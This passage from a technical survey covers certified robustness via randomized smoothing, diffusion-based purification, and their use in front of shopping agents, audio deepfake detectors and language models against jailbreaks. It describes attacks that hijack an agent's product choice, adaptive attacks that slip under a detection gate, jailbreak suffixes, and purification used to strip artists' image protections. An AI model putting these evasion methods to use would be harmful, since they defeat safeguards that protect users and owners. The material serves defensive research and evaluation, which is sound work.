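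DiffPure also adds noise, and its defenders hope that the noise hides the perturbation. Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on that. The defender classifies many noisy copies of the image, returns the most common label, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the centre could move before the label changed. Write f for the classifier that labels each noisy copy, including any denoiser in front of it. The smoothed classifier is then

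$$g(x)=\text{the label } c \text{ with the largest } \Pr\big[f(x+n)=c\big].$$

### The certified radius

Lécuyer and colleagues proved a first guarantee of this kind. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone.

Suppose f gives label c to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. The defender knows nothing else about f, so the proof has to assume the worst classifier with that p. At any point z, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is

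$$\exp\!\left(\frac{e^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert e\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows in the direction of e. The worst classifier therefore gives label c to the points that lie furthest in the opposite direction, where the shift removes the most probability. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to e, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Moving the centre by e brings it closer to the plane by ‖e‖, so the share of copies with label c falls to

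$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert e\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than half as long as

$$\lVert e\rVert_2 < R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. A perturbation of norm 0.5 can lower the share of copies with the right label to 91% at worst, and one of norm 1 to 63%.

This two-class form assumes that all the remaining copies could get a single other label. If the defender also knows that no other label gets more than a share q of the copies, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2, which is at least as large.

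The four-pixel wall shows that the formula can be exact. Suppose a model labels a wall "dark" when the average of its pixels is below 110. The image (106, 96, 109, 101) has an average of 103, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label adds 7 levels to each pixel and has an ℓ2 norm of 14. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to each pixel, the average of a noisy copy has a standard deviation of 5. The label stays "dark" with probability Φ(7/5), or 92%, so the certified radius is 10 × 1.4 = 14, the same as the norm of the smallest perturbation. For a network with curved decision boundaries, the real distance to a wrong label can be larger than the certified radius.

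### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, f first labels 100 noisy copies to find the label that is probably most common. It then labels 100,000 new copies, and the number that get that label gives a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the defender puts it into the formula for R. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

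Each certificate thus has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Allowing for sampling error also makes the radius smaller. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.9865, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.11 instead of the 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give.

The number of samples also limits the radius, even when every sample gets the same label. The largest radius the defender can certify is 1.50σ after 100 identical labels, 3.20σ after 10,000 and 3.81σ after 100,000. Because this limit grows so slowly, a much larger radius requires stronger noise.

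Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Predicting a label without calculating a radius is much faster, at 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system has to abstain when the leading label is not clearly ahead. It abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit abstention by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The right label may then get barely more than half of the votes, so the system repeatedly abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the right label keeps a clear lead.

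The guarantee applies to the vote, so a system that labels only one noisy copy to save time is not covered. The guarantee also requires noise that the attacker can't predict. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, so certified accuracy at radius r counts the test images whose label is both correct and certified to at least r.

### Denoised smoothing

The radius is large only if f recognises noisy images, which an ordinary classifier has not learned to do. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof makes no assumption about f, so it still holds when f is the denoiser and classifier together. A bad denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but it can't make the certificate false. The denoiser only has to remove the defender's noise, and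 may leave the attacker's perturbation untouched.

Denoised smoothing can certify the robustness of an online image-recognition service that the defender cannot retrain. On ImageNet, however, it certified only 33% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for a classifier trained on noisy images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. A diffusion model expects images of the form √α x + √(1 − α) z, where z is noise of variance 1. Multiplying the smoothed observation x + n by √α gives this form if

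$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances. Noise with σ = 0.5 therefore has σ = 1 on the model's scale, and α is 1/2. The model denoises each copy once at the matching noise level, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Without any retraining, this certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, 14 points more than the best earlier method. The classifier alone was 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. The table shows what different amounts of noise cost:

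| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies, noise of 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.80, however good the classifier is.

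The results are partly due to the classifier, which had also been trained on a larger collection of pictures. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, such a classifier reached 63.0%, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised pictures raised its score to 63.8%. Much of its weakness therefore came from not having been trained on the denoiser's output.

Training on many noise levels improved the denoiser even at a single level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues added noise of 0.5 to CIFAR-10 images, denoised them and measured how often an ordinary classifier recognised them. It recognised 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on a diffusion model's full range.

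### One denoising step or many

Diffusion models normally denoise in many small steps, yet classifiers recognised pictures better after a single step. One step approximates the posterior mean, while the usual chain produces a sample from the posterior, whose sharp details may belong to a different object. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues explain that the first step already has all the available information about the picture, and each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

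The example with a signal of +1 or −1 shows how this reduces the radius. Suppose the true signal is +1, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the label is the sign of the denoised value. The posterior mean has the right sign in 97.7% of draws, which gives a radius of 1, the exact distance to the boundary. A posterior sample has the right sign in only 96.6% of draws, which reduces the radius to 0.91.

In this example, a chain without fresh noise would do as well as the single step, because it also returns the sign of the observation. The experiments also indicate that randomness causes the harm. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic sampler that ran the network 35 times per image did better than one step. At σ = 1, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% with one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% with another. These accuracies are not certified, and certifying with this sampler would take about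 35 times as much computation for denoising.

Another way to reduce the randomness is to denoise each noisy copy several times and take a vote. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) tested DensePure, which does this, in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, one-step denoising certified 61.0% of pictures, while DensePure certified 57.0% with one denoising run per copy and 64.6% with a vote over five. At radius 1.0, the vote was three points behind one-step denoising. It also took 52 minutes per picture, compared with just under 4 for one-step denoising.

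### Extra votes, guidance and variable noise

Denoising takes far longer than classifying. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of a picture and 11 seconds to classify them. Their method therefore denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little new noise each time, and averages a noise-trained classifier's confidence over those versions.

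Their main results for ImageNet are 48.2% certified at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5. These figures are inconsistent, because every picture certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0. When Lei and colleagues reran the method with a smaller classifier, it certified 62.2% at radius 0.5, slightly more than one-step denoising, but only 36.4% at radius 1.0, where one-step denoising certified 41.4%.

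Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, start from pure noise and pull the diffusion model's estimate towards the received image at each step. Every pull reveals a little about that image, masked by the noise of the step. Results from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what an output reveals about its input, show how the pulls add up. Looks at the image with noise levels σ₁, …, σₖ count as one look with noise level

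$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2+\dots+1/\sigma_k^2}}.$$

Four looks at the input at noise level 1 count as one look at noise level 0.5. The method stops the guidance once its looks add up to one look at the chosen σ, so the radius formula stays the same.

At σ = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the five-vote version correctly labelled 60.4%, 46.8% and 32.0% of pictures with some certified radius, however small. One-step denoising did so for 62.0%, 38.4% and 26.8%. The test used only 250 pictures and did not measure certified accuracy at larger radii.

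The printed algorithm also departs from the proof, setting the allowance to 1/σ when the proof requires 1/σ². The two values are equal at σ = 1. At 1.5 and 2.0, the printed allowance corresponds to noise of only 1.22 and 1.41, which would make the task easier at the two levels where the method did better. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the comparison was unfair and the certificates were too generous.

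Another approach is to choose σ separately for each picture, but an attacker might then change the choice, which would invalidate the proof. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified radius. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify the choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

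On ImageNet, one system that chooses σ for each picture certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% of pictures at radii of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, respectively. In the same tests, one-step denoising did better at the first three radii with σ fixed at 0.5, and at the last with σ fixed at 1.0. Choosing σ per picture lets a single system cover both small and large radii, but takes about 60% more computing time.

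### Certified accuracy by 2026

Lei and colleagues removed the separate denoiser. They trained one network to give a picture the same internal representation at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to predict labels. Using 10,000 noisy copies, one version certified a picture in 6 seconds instead of almost 4 minutes, and was more accurate at every radius than their rerun of one-step denoising. A deeper version, using 100,000 noisy copies, took 1 minute 41 seconds and produced the figures in the table.

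The main alternative to smoothing is a contractive network, whose scores can't change faster than its input. The top label's lead over the runner-up then gives a certified radius directly, with no sampling and no chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. The paper's ImageNet network for radius 1 was 41.0% accurate on clean pictures and certified 22.4% of them.

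| Method on ImageNet | Year | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise | 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Custom denoiser | 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| One-step diffusion denoising | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| One network that denoises and classifies | 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Noise level chosen per picture | 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
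| Contractive network | 2026 | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The methods use different classifiers and training data, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the newer methods in the table do not beat the 2022 result at radii 0.5 and 1.0. *LipNeXt* gives the best deterministic result in the comparison, but at radius 1.0 it certifies less than half as many pictures as one-step diffusion denoising.

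To reduce computation, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives certificates from a pretrained network's internal features. On ImageNet, its method beat every benchmark method except those that use diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict the vote's outcome and calibrates the predictions on examples. Such calibration usually guarantees a low error rate only for inputs that resemble those examples, and an attacker's inputs may not.

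*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the input and uses it to calculate the effect of the noise. This cuts the computation almost tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices, but the confidence bound then applies to the approximation's votes, not the real network's. The approximation assumes small noise, whereas noise of σ = 0.25 on a 224 × 224 colour picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 97. These certificates are therefore not comparable with those from running the real network.

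### How little an ℓ2 radius covers

Most attacks on images use an ℓ∞ budget, so a defender has to convert it. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every one of them by 8 levels, which gives an ℓ2 norm of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2.$$

That is more than 24 times the radius of 0.5 at which diffusion denoising certified 71.1%. Even a change of one level in every value has a norm of 1.52, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to a change of only a third of a level in every value. It covers larger changes if they are confined to fewer values, such as a change of 8 levels in 250 values.

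Adding more noise can't close this gap. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 unanimous votes would require a σ of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Even at σ = 2, accuracy on clean pictures with one-step denoising was only 46.8% in tests by Shpilevskiy and colleagues.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because the noise averages out over more pixels. But the attacker also has more pixels to change. A picture four times as wide and four times as high can tolerate about four times as much noise, but the ℓ2 norm of an 8-level change to every pixel is also four times as large.

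On CIFAR-10, a change within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, so those pictures are also robust to every attack within that ℓ∞ budget. The best adversarially trained classifiers keep more than 70% accuracy under the attacks that researchers have tried. Part of the difference arises because the ℓ2 ball also includes many concentrated changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

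### Whether certificates matter in practice

Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their attacks on diffusion purifiers, objecting that the guarantees cover only small ℓ2 perturbations, need thousands of samples per input, and exclude invisible changes larger than the radius. The figures above support all three objections. For example, brightening a whole picture by one level is invisible but exceeds a radius of 0.5.

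No new attack can overturn a valid certificate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stress that a certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Attacks with better gradients lowered the measured robust accuracy of DiffPure, a defence from 2022, to about 46% on CIFAR-10, well below earlier estimates. A better attack could not do the same to the 71.1% that diffusion denoising, another 2022 defence, certified on ImageNet. That figure could still be invalidated by a software error, predictable noise or a mistake in the proof.

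Certificates are therefore suitable when the attacker can make only a small ℓ2 change and the defender can run the network thousands of times per input. The smoothed classifier may still label inputs with larger changes correctly, but the defender has to test this by attacking the whole pipeline, including the vote.

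## Using a denoiser in front of agents, audio systems and language models

Most tests of purifiers use photographs of one object that fills much of the picture. But a purifier can also erase the few small letters that an online shopping agent may have to read, or the faint traces of a voice generator that a fake-speech detector relies on. Text raises a different problem because it has no continuous values to which a denoiser could add Gaussian noise.

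### Agents that read photographs and shop pages

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Lin and colleagues built an agent on one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and used a protocol they call AgenticPure to test purifiers placed in front of it. In the first task, the agent answers questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA dataset. In the second, it sees a 960 × 540 pixel web-shop page with five product cards and has to pick the product a user asked for.

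An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by up to 8 brightness levels. On a shop page, the attacker controls only the photo of one product that the agent should not choose, and can change its pixels by up to 64 levels to make the agent choose it. Changes this large are visible, but two people sorted the altered photos into product classes at least as accurately as clean ones.

In the main tests, the attacker knows the agent's model but not the purifier. The researchers prepared eight perturbations for each shop page. Five vary smoothly across the photo, and three are "web-hardened", or optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A defence's score on each page is its result against the worst of the eight.

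The study covers SSNI and two versions of Divide-and-Conquer, one with the original 200 denoising steps and one with only four. It also includes DiffCAP, which sets its noise level by applying a stopping rule to the image's features, and a plain purifier with a fixed noise level. The alternatives that need little compute are JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per pixel, and added Gaussian noise.

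### The cost of resizing

The diffusion model behind these purifiers works on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. The official Divide-and-Conquer software resizes every input to that size. Lin and colleagues also ran the purifiers on overlapping tiles of the full-resolution input and blended the results. The table gives the clean cost in percentage points:

| Purifier | Text in photographs | Shop pages | Seconds per purification of a shop page |
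|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, resized | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, tiles | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps, tiles | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Resizing destroys small text before the diffusion model starts. On 1,000 new questions, resizing lowered the score by 41.5 points, while the four-step version on tiles lowered it by 5.9.

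The gap between 4.0 and 11.4 points comes mostly from voting, not from the number of steps. The 4.0 is the loss after a vote over 20 purifications, while the 11.4 is an average over four separate ones. The four-step version loses 10.8 points when averaged the same way. A system that purifies each photograph only once should therefore lose about 11 points.

### Purifiers against cheap transformations

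On 60 shop pages with web-hardened perturbations, accuracy was 85.0% with four-step Divide-and-Conquer. Lin and colleagues compared it with computationally light transformations, set to lower clean accuracy by no more than Divide-and-Conquer did. The best of these reached 40.0%. Stronger JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for Divide-and-Conquer.

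The advantage also held on new pages and with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the purifier kept 78.3% and the best matched transformation 28.3%.

JPEG's effectiveness as a defence depends heavily on which quality settings the attacker prepares for. On the text photographs, accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 66.9% against a set of perturbations hardened only for qualities of 60 and above. It fell to 57.1% when the set also included a perturbation hardened for qualities down to 10. An attacker who guesses that a website might use a common transformation can therefore prepare for it and make it less effective. Against the enlarged set, accuracy was 87.6% with four-step Divide-and-Conquer, 84.7% with SSNI and 60.6% with DiffCAP, compared with 22.8% for the undefended agent.

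On shop pages, the purifiers' robustness came from the overall amount of noise. Removing the mask that sets where Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise changed accuracy by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error. SSNI, which sets a separate noise level for each input, kept 56.7%, while a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%. Adding a smooth perturbation to a photo raised SSNI's estimate by only about 1%.

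The agent's choice depends on the product photos, and purifying only those photos lowered its accuracy on clean pages about as much as purifying the whole page.

### When the attacker knows the agent's purifier

Lin and colleagues then attacked each defence directly on the shop pages. The attack took 60 gradient steps, each computed through every tile and denoising step and averaged over two noise draws. For JPEG, it used an approximate gradient. The score for each page is the defence's worst result against a pixel-by-pixel perturbation, a smooth one and the earlier one made without knowledge of the defence.

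| Defence | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| The same with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
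| Gaussian noise of 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |

Every defence lost accuracy, and JPEG compression and Gaussian noise lost most of theirs. Divide-and-Conquer remained much more accurate than both, but an attacker who knew about the defence still made the agent choose wrongly on more than 40% of pages.

The noisier variant's 80.8% is the most promising figure but also one of the least tested. Lin and colleagues tried a longer attack only on the ordinary four-step version and the fixed noise level. Tripling the attack's steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed level's accuracy by another 15 points on 20 pages, so the noisier variant might also do worse under a longer attack.

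The same check lowered the four-step version's accuracy only from 97.5% to 95.0%. Both figures are far above the 57.5% in the main test, so the check used either easier pages or a weaker attack. The check is therefore poor evidence that the main attack found the worst perturbations.

With an attack budget of 128 levels, half the brightness range, the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% on ten pages. Some correct choices may survive even a perfect attack because the attacker can't alter the photo of the right product, so this result is weaker evidence of a faulty attack than it would normally be.

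### Purifying speech

A purifier for speech recognition only has to keep the words intelligible, but a purifier for deepfake detection has to preserve the faint artefacts of voice generation that the detector relies on. Strong purification may remove these artefacts together with the attack. To evade the detector, an attacker perturbs a fake recording until the detector classifies it as genuine.

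In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan avoid purifying every recording strongly. Their method first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. An image diffusion model, fine-tuned on genuine and fake speech, purifies the spectrogram lightly, and the method converts the result back into sound. It then computes

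$$d(v)=s(v)-s(\hat v),$$

where v is the original recording, v̂ the lightly purified one, and s the detector's score for genuine speech. A light purification should change an ordinary recording's score very little, but it often disrupts an attack. If d is unusually large compared with its values on ordinary recordings, the method purifies the original again with much more noise. Otherwise the detector's first score stands.

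Kayhan and Yan report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. The attacked figures below are averages over three attacks by someone who doesn't know the defence:

| Detector | Attack | No defence | Same purification for all | Gated purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | No | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| AASIST | Yes | 52.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
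| RawGAT-ST | No | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| RawGAT-ST | Yes | 22.7% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | No | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Res-TSSDNet | Yes | 48.7% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

The gate helps even in the attacked tests because half of those recordings are genuine, and most of the genuine ones pass through unchanged. This lets the defender purify the rest more strongly. Applying that stronger level to every recording gave more errors than a moderate level in all nine combinations of detector and attack.

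An attacker who knows the method can keep d just below the threshold. The gate flagged over 90% of attacked recordings in the first tests but only about a third under this adaptive attack. The error rate rose to 25.0% for AASIST and 13.3% for RawGAT-ST, compared with 26.7% and 14.2% when every recording received the same purification. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the differences amount to two fake recordings for AASIST and one for RawGAT-ST. Rounding the sound values gave a lower error rate on AASIST, 16.7%.

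All the adaptive error rates may be too low, because the attack relied on BPDA's approximate gradients. Like SSNI's noise estimate, the gate depends on a signal that the attacker can influence.

### Random changes to text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings, so adding a little noise to the number would produce an arbitrary token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attack by how many tokens it changes. This kind of attack resembles replacing a few measurements with arbitrary values, and the defender again has to rely on the unaltered parts.

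One way around the problem is to add noise to the values the network computes from the text, instead of to the text itself. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffuseDef, which uses a diffusion model to denoise these values before a classifier uses them. But changing one word can change the values a lot, so limiting how much of the text an attacker can change doesn't guarantee that the values change only slightly.

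Most other defences make several randomly changed copies of the text and combine the model's answers to them. One way to change the copies is masking, which hides random words. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues have the language model fill in the hidden words before it classifies each copy. When more than 60% of the words are hidden, they delete the gaps instead, because guessing so many words could change the meaning.

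On film reviews, this gave a clean accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 89.0% for the undefended model, and raised accuracy under one attack from 52.0% to 64.5%. Masking without filling the gaps gave only 84.0% clean accuracy and 52.5% under the attack. As with denoised smoothing for images, filling the gaps doesn't invalidate a certificate, because the denoiser receives only the masked copy.

Other defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to the request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing a few of those characters usually breaks the attack. Its defence randomly edits characters in several copies of the prompt, takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are acceptable, and returns an answer from the majority. It cut the success rate of one such attack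 on Vicuna, an open model, from 98% to below 1%.

Random edits also damage ordinary prompts. When the defence made 20 copies of each prompt and edited 5% of the characters in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defence was less effective against jailbreaks written in ordinary language; it only halved their success rate on Vicuna.

Rewriting a prompt preserves more of its meaning, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes meaning-preserving changes. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that many such defences need a second language model to rewrite prompts or judge answers. The second model adds computation, and the defender has to protect it too.

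### What the guarantees for text cover

Masking can give a certificate with no assumption about how the attack works. Suppose a prompt has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them at random, and the attacker has replaced R tokens. The attacker can influence only copies that contain at least one replaced token. If there are two possible labels and one gets a share p of the votes on the original prompt, that label is certain to keep its majority when

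$$p-\left(1-\frac{\binom{N-R}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)>\frac12.$$

If an attacker replaces three of 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten, 27% of the copies contain a replaced token, so the label needs more than 77% of the votes to be certified. If each copy keeps half of the tokens, even one replacement appears in half of the copies, and no majority is large enough. Keeping few tokens makes a certificate possible but gives the model little text to classify. If the attacker controls 20 of the 100 tokens, a certificate is possible only when each copy keeps at most three.

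Cheng and colleagues use this kind of masking against jailbreaks and train the model to judge incomplete prompts. Their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% with random character edits.

However, their printed condition for certification is too weak. For two labels, it requires only that p exceed the share of copies the attacker can influence, when p should exceed that share plus one half. It would certify a 60% majority even if the attacker could influence half of the copies and reduce that majority to 10%. The measured success rates don't depend on this formula, but any certified radius computed from it would be unreliable.

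SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker because it assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with seven billion parameters. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For one model and attack, they fitted

$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

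They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes. In this example, six changes are enough for ε = 5%. The engineer has to measure ε on known attacks, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who designs a prompt to survive random edits. Robey and colleagues tried such an attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, but a better attack might succeed. Later researchers mostly use SmoothLLM as a baseline. Its results on models from 2023 are weak evidence of how well it would protect current ones.

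Separate robustness certificates for text and pictures don't guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose a safety filter flags 97.7% of randomly changed copies of a post as harmful. Changing only the picture could lower this to 69%, and changing only the words could lower it to 68% if the change affected 30% of the copies. The filter would still flag a majority in either case, but both changes together could reduce the share to 44%. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate that covers both at once. This is useful for posts whose picture and caption are harmless separately but abusive together.

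### When the perturbation protects the image

Some artists and photographers add perturbations to their pictures to stop image generators from editing them or imitating their style. Here purification is the attack, because it is used to remove that protection. The owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing the picture, while the attacker can choose the purifier and the editing model afterwards.

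Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protections with a budget of 16 levels on 2,100 editing tasks. Their strongest purifier adds Gaussian noise and then has a large image model reconstruct the picture. They fine-tuned that model on about 2,000 ordinary photographs with added noise and used no protected pictures.

To measure success, they compared edits of the purified pictures with edits of the clean originals. For a protection called AdvPaint, purification raised the similarity from 13.83 to 19.35 dB. Unprotected pictures reached 19.58 dB after the same purification, so almost none of the protection remained. Across the six protections, purification reduced a measure of the difference between the two sets of edits by roughly 50% to 70%. It took about a minute per picture.

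The best noise level was 5% to 10% of the brightness range against the milder protections, and 15% to 20% against those that distorted pictures most. Some protections fail even without a purpose-built purifier. Against DiffusionGuard, one of the six protections, plain JPEG compression restored editing better than the large model did at a budget of 8 levels. Zhao and colleagues also gave protected pictures to five publicly available editing systems, and all five edited them about as well as clean ones.

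The protections in the main tests were made for one editing model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none was optimised against the new purifier. A protection designed to survive several purifiers might last longer, but the picture's owner would still have to anticipate models released later. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining such protections with records of a picture's origin and enforcement by the platforms that host it.

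### Choosing the settings

A deployer should choose the resolution first, because no later setting can restore text that resizing has destroyed. Splitting the image into tiles avoids that loss, but the tile layout also needs testing. When Lin and colleagues placed tiles every 128 pixels instead of every 224, the accuracy of four-step Divide-and-Conquer on attacked shop pages fell to 74.2%.

The next choice is the noise level. For the plain purifier on shop pages, accuracy against an unaware attacker stopped improving well before the clean cost stopped rising:

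| Noise level | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Based on these figures alone, a noise level of about 0.2 would be best. However, extra noise outside the mask raised the accuracy of Divide-and-Conquer from 57.5% to 80.8% under the adaptive attack, after making almost no difference against an attacker unaware of the defence. Deployers should therefore test against an adaptive attack when choosing the noise level.

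Running more purifications per input reduces the accuracy lost on clean inputs but increases the delay. For photographs of text, one four-step purification takes 1.4 seconds on an H100 and lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points. Voting over 20 purifications reduces the loss to 4 points but takes 28 seconds if they run one after another. A single 200-step purification takes 64 seconds and is no more accurate than a four-step one.

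A gate saves some time on ordinary inputs, but they can still be slow to process. Kayhan and Yan's method applies light purification to every recording, so an ordinary one still took 8 to 15 seconds, compared with 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one. With text, ten copies of a prompt require ten runs of the language model, plus any runs needed to fill gaps or judge answers.

Small losses in clean accuracy also accumulate when an agent makes many decisions. Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy on shop pages from 93% to 90%. If errors were independent, an agent would get ten such decisions in a row right 48% of the time without the purifier and 35% with it.

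Whether the defence is worth the loss of accuracy on clean pages depends on how often attacks occur. Without a defence, the agent was at most 28% accurate on pages attacked with the eight prepared perturbations. Four-step Divide-and-Conquer raised this to 87.5%, so it makes the agent more accurate overall once attackers reach about 5% of pages. If attackers know the purifier and the agent's accuracy on attacked pages falls to 57.5%, the break-even point rises to about 9%, and a stronger attack would raise it further. A deployer who considers a hijacked purchase worse than an ordinary mistake would accept the loss of clean accuracy at a lower rate of attack.
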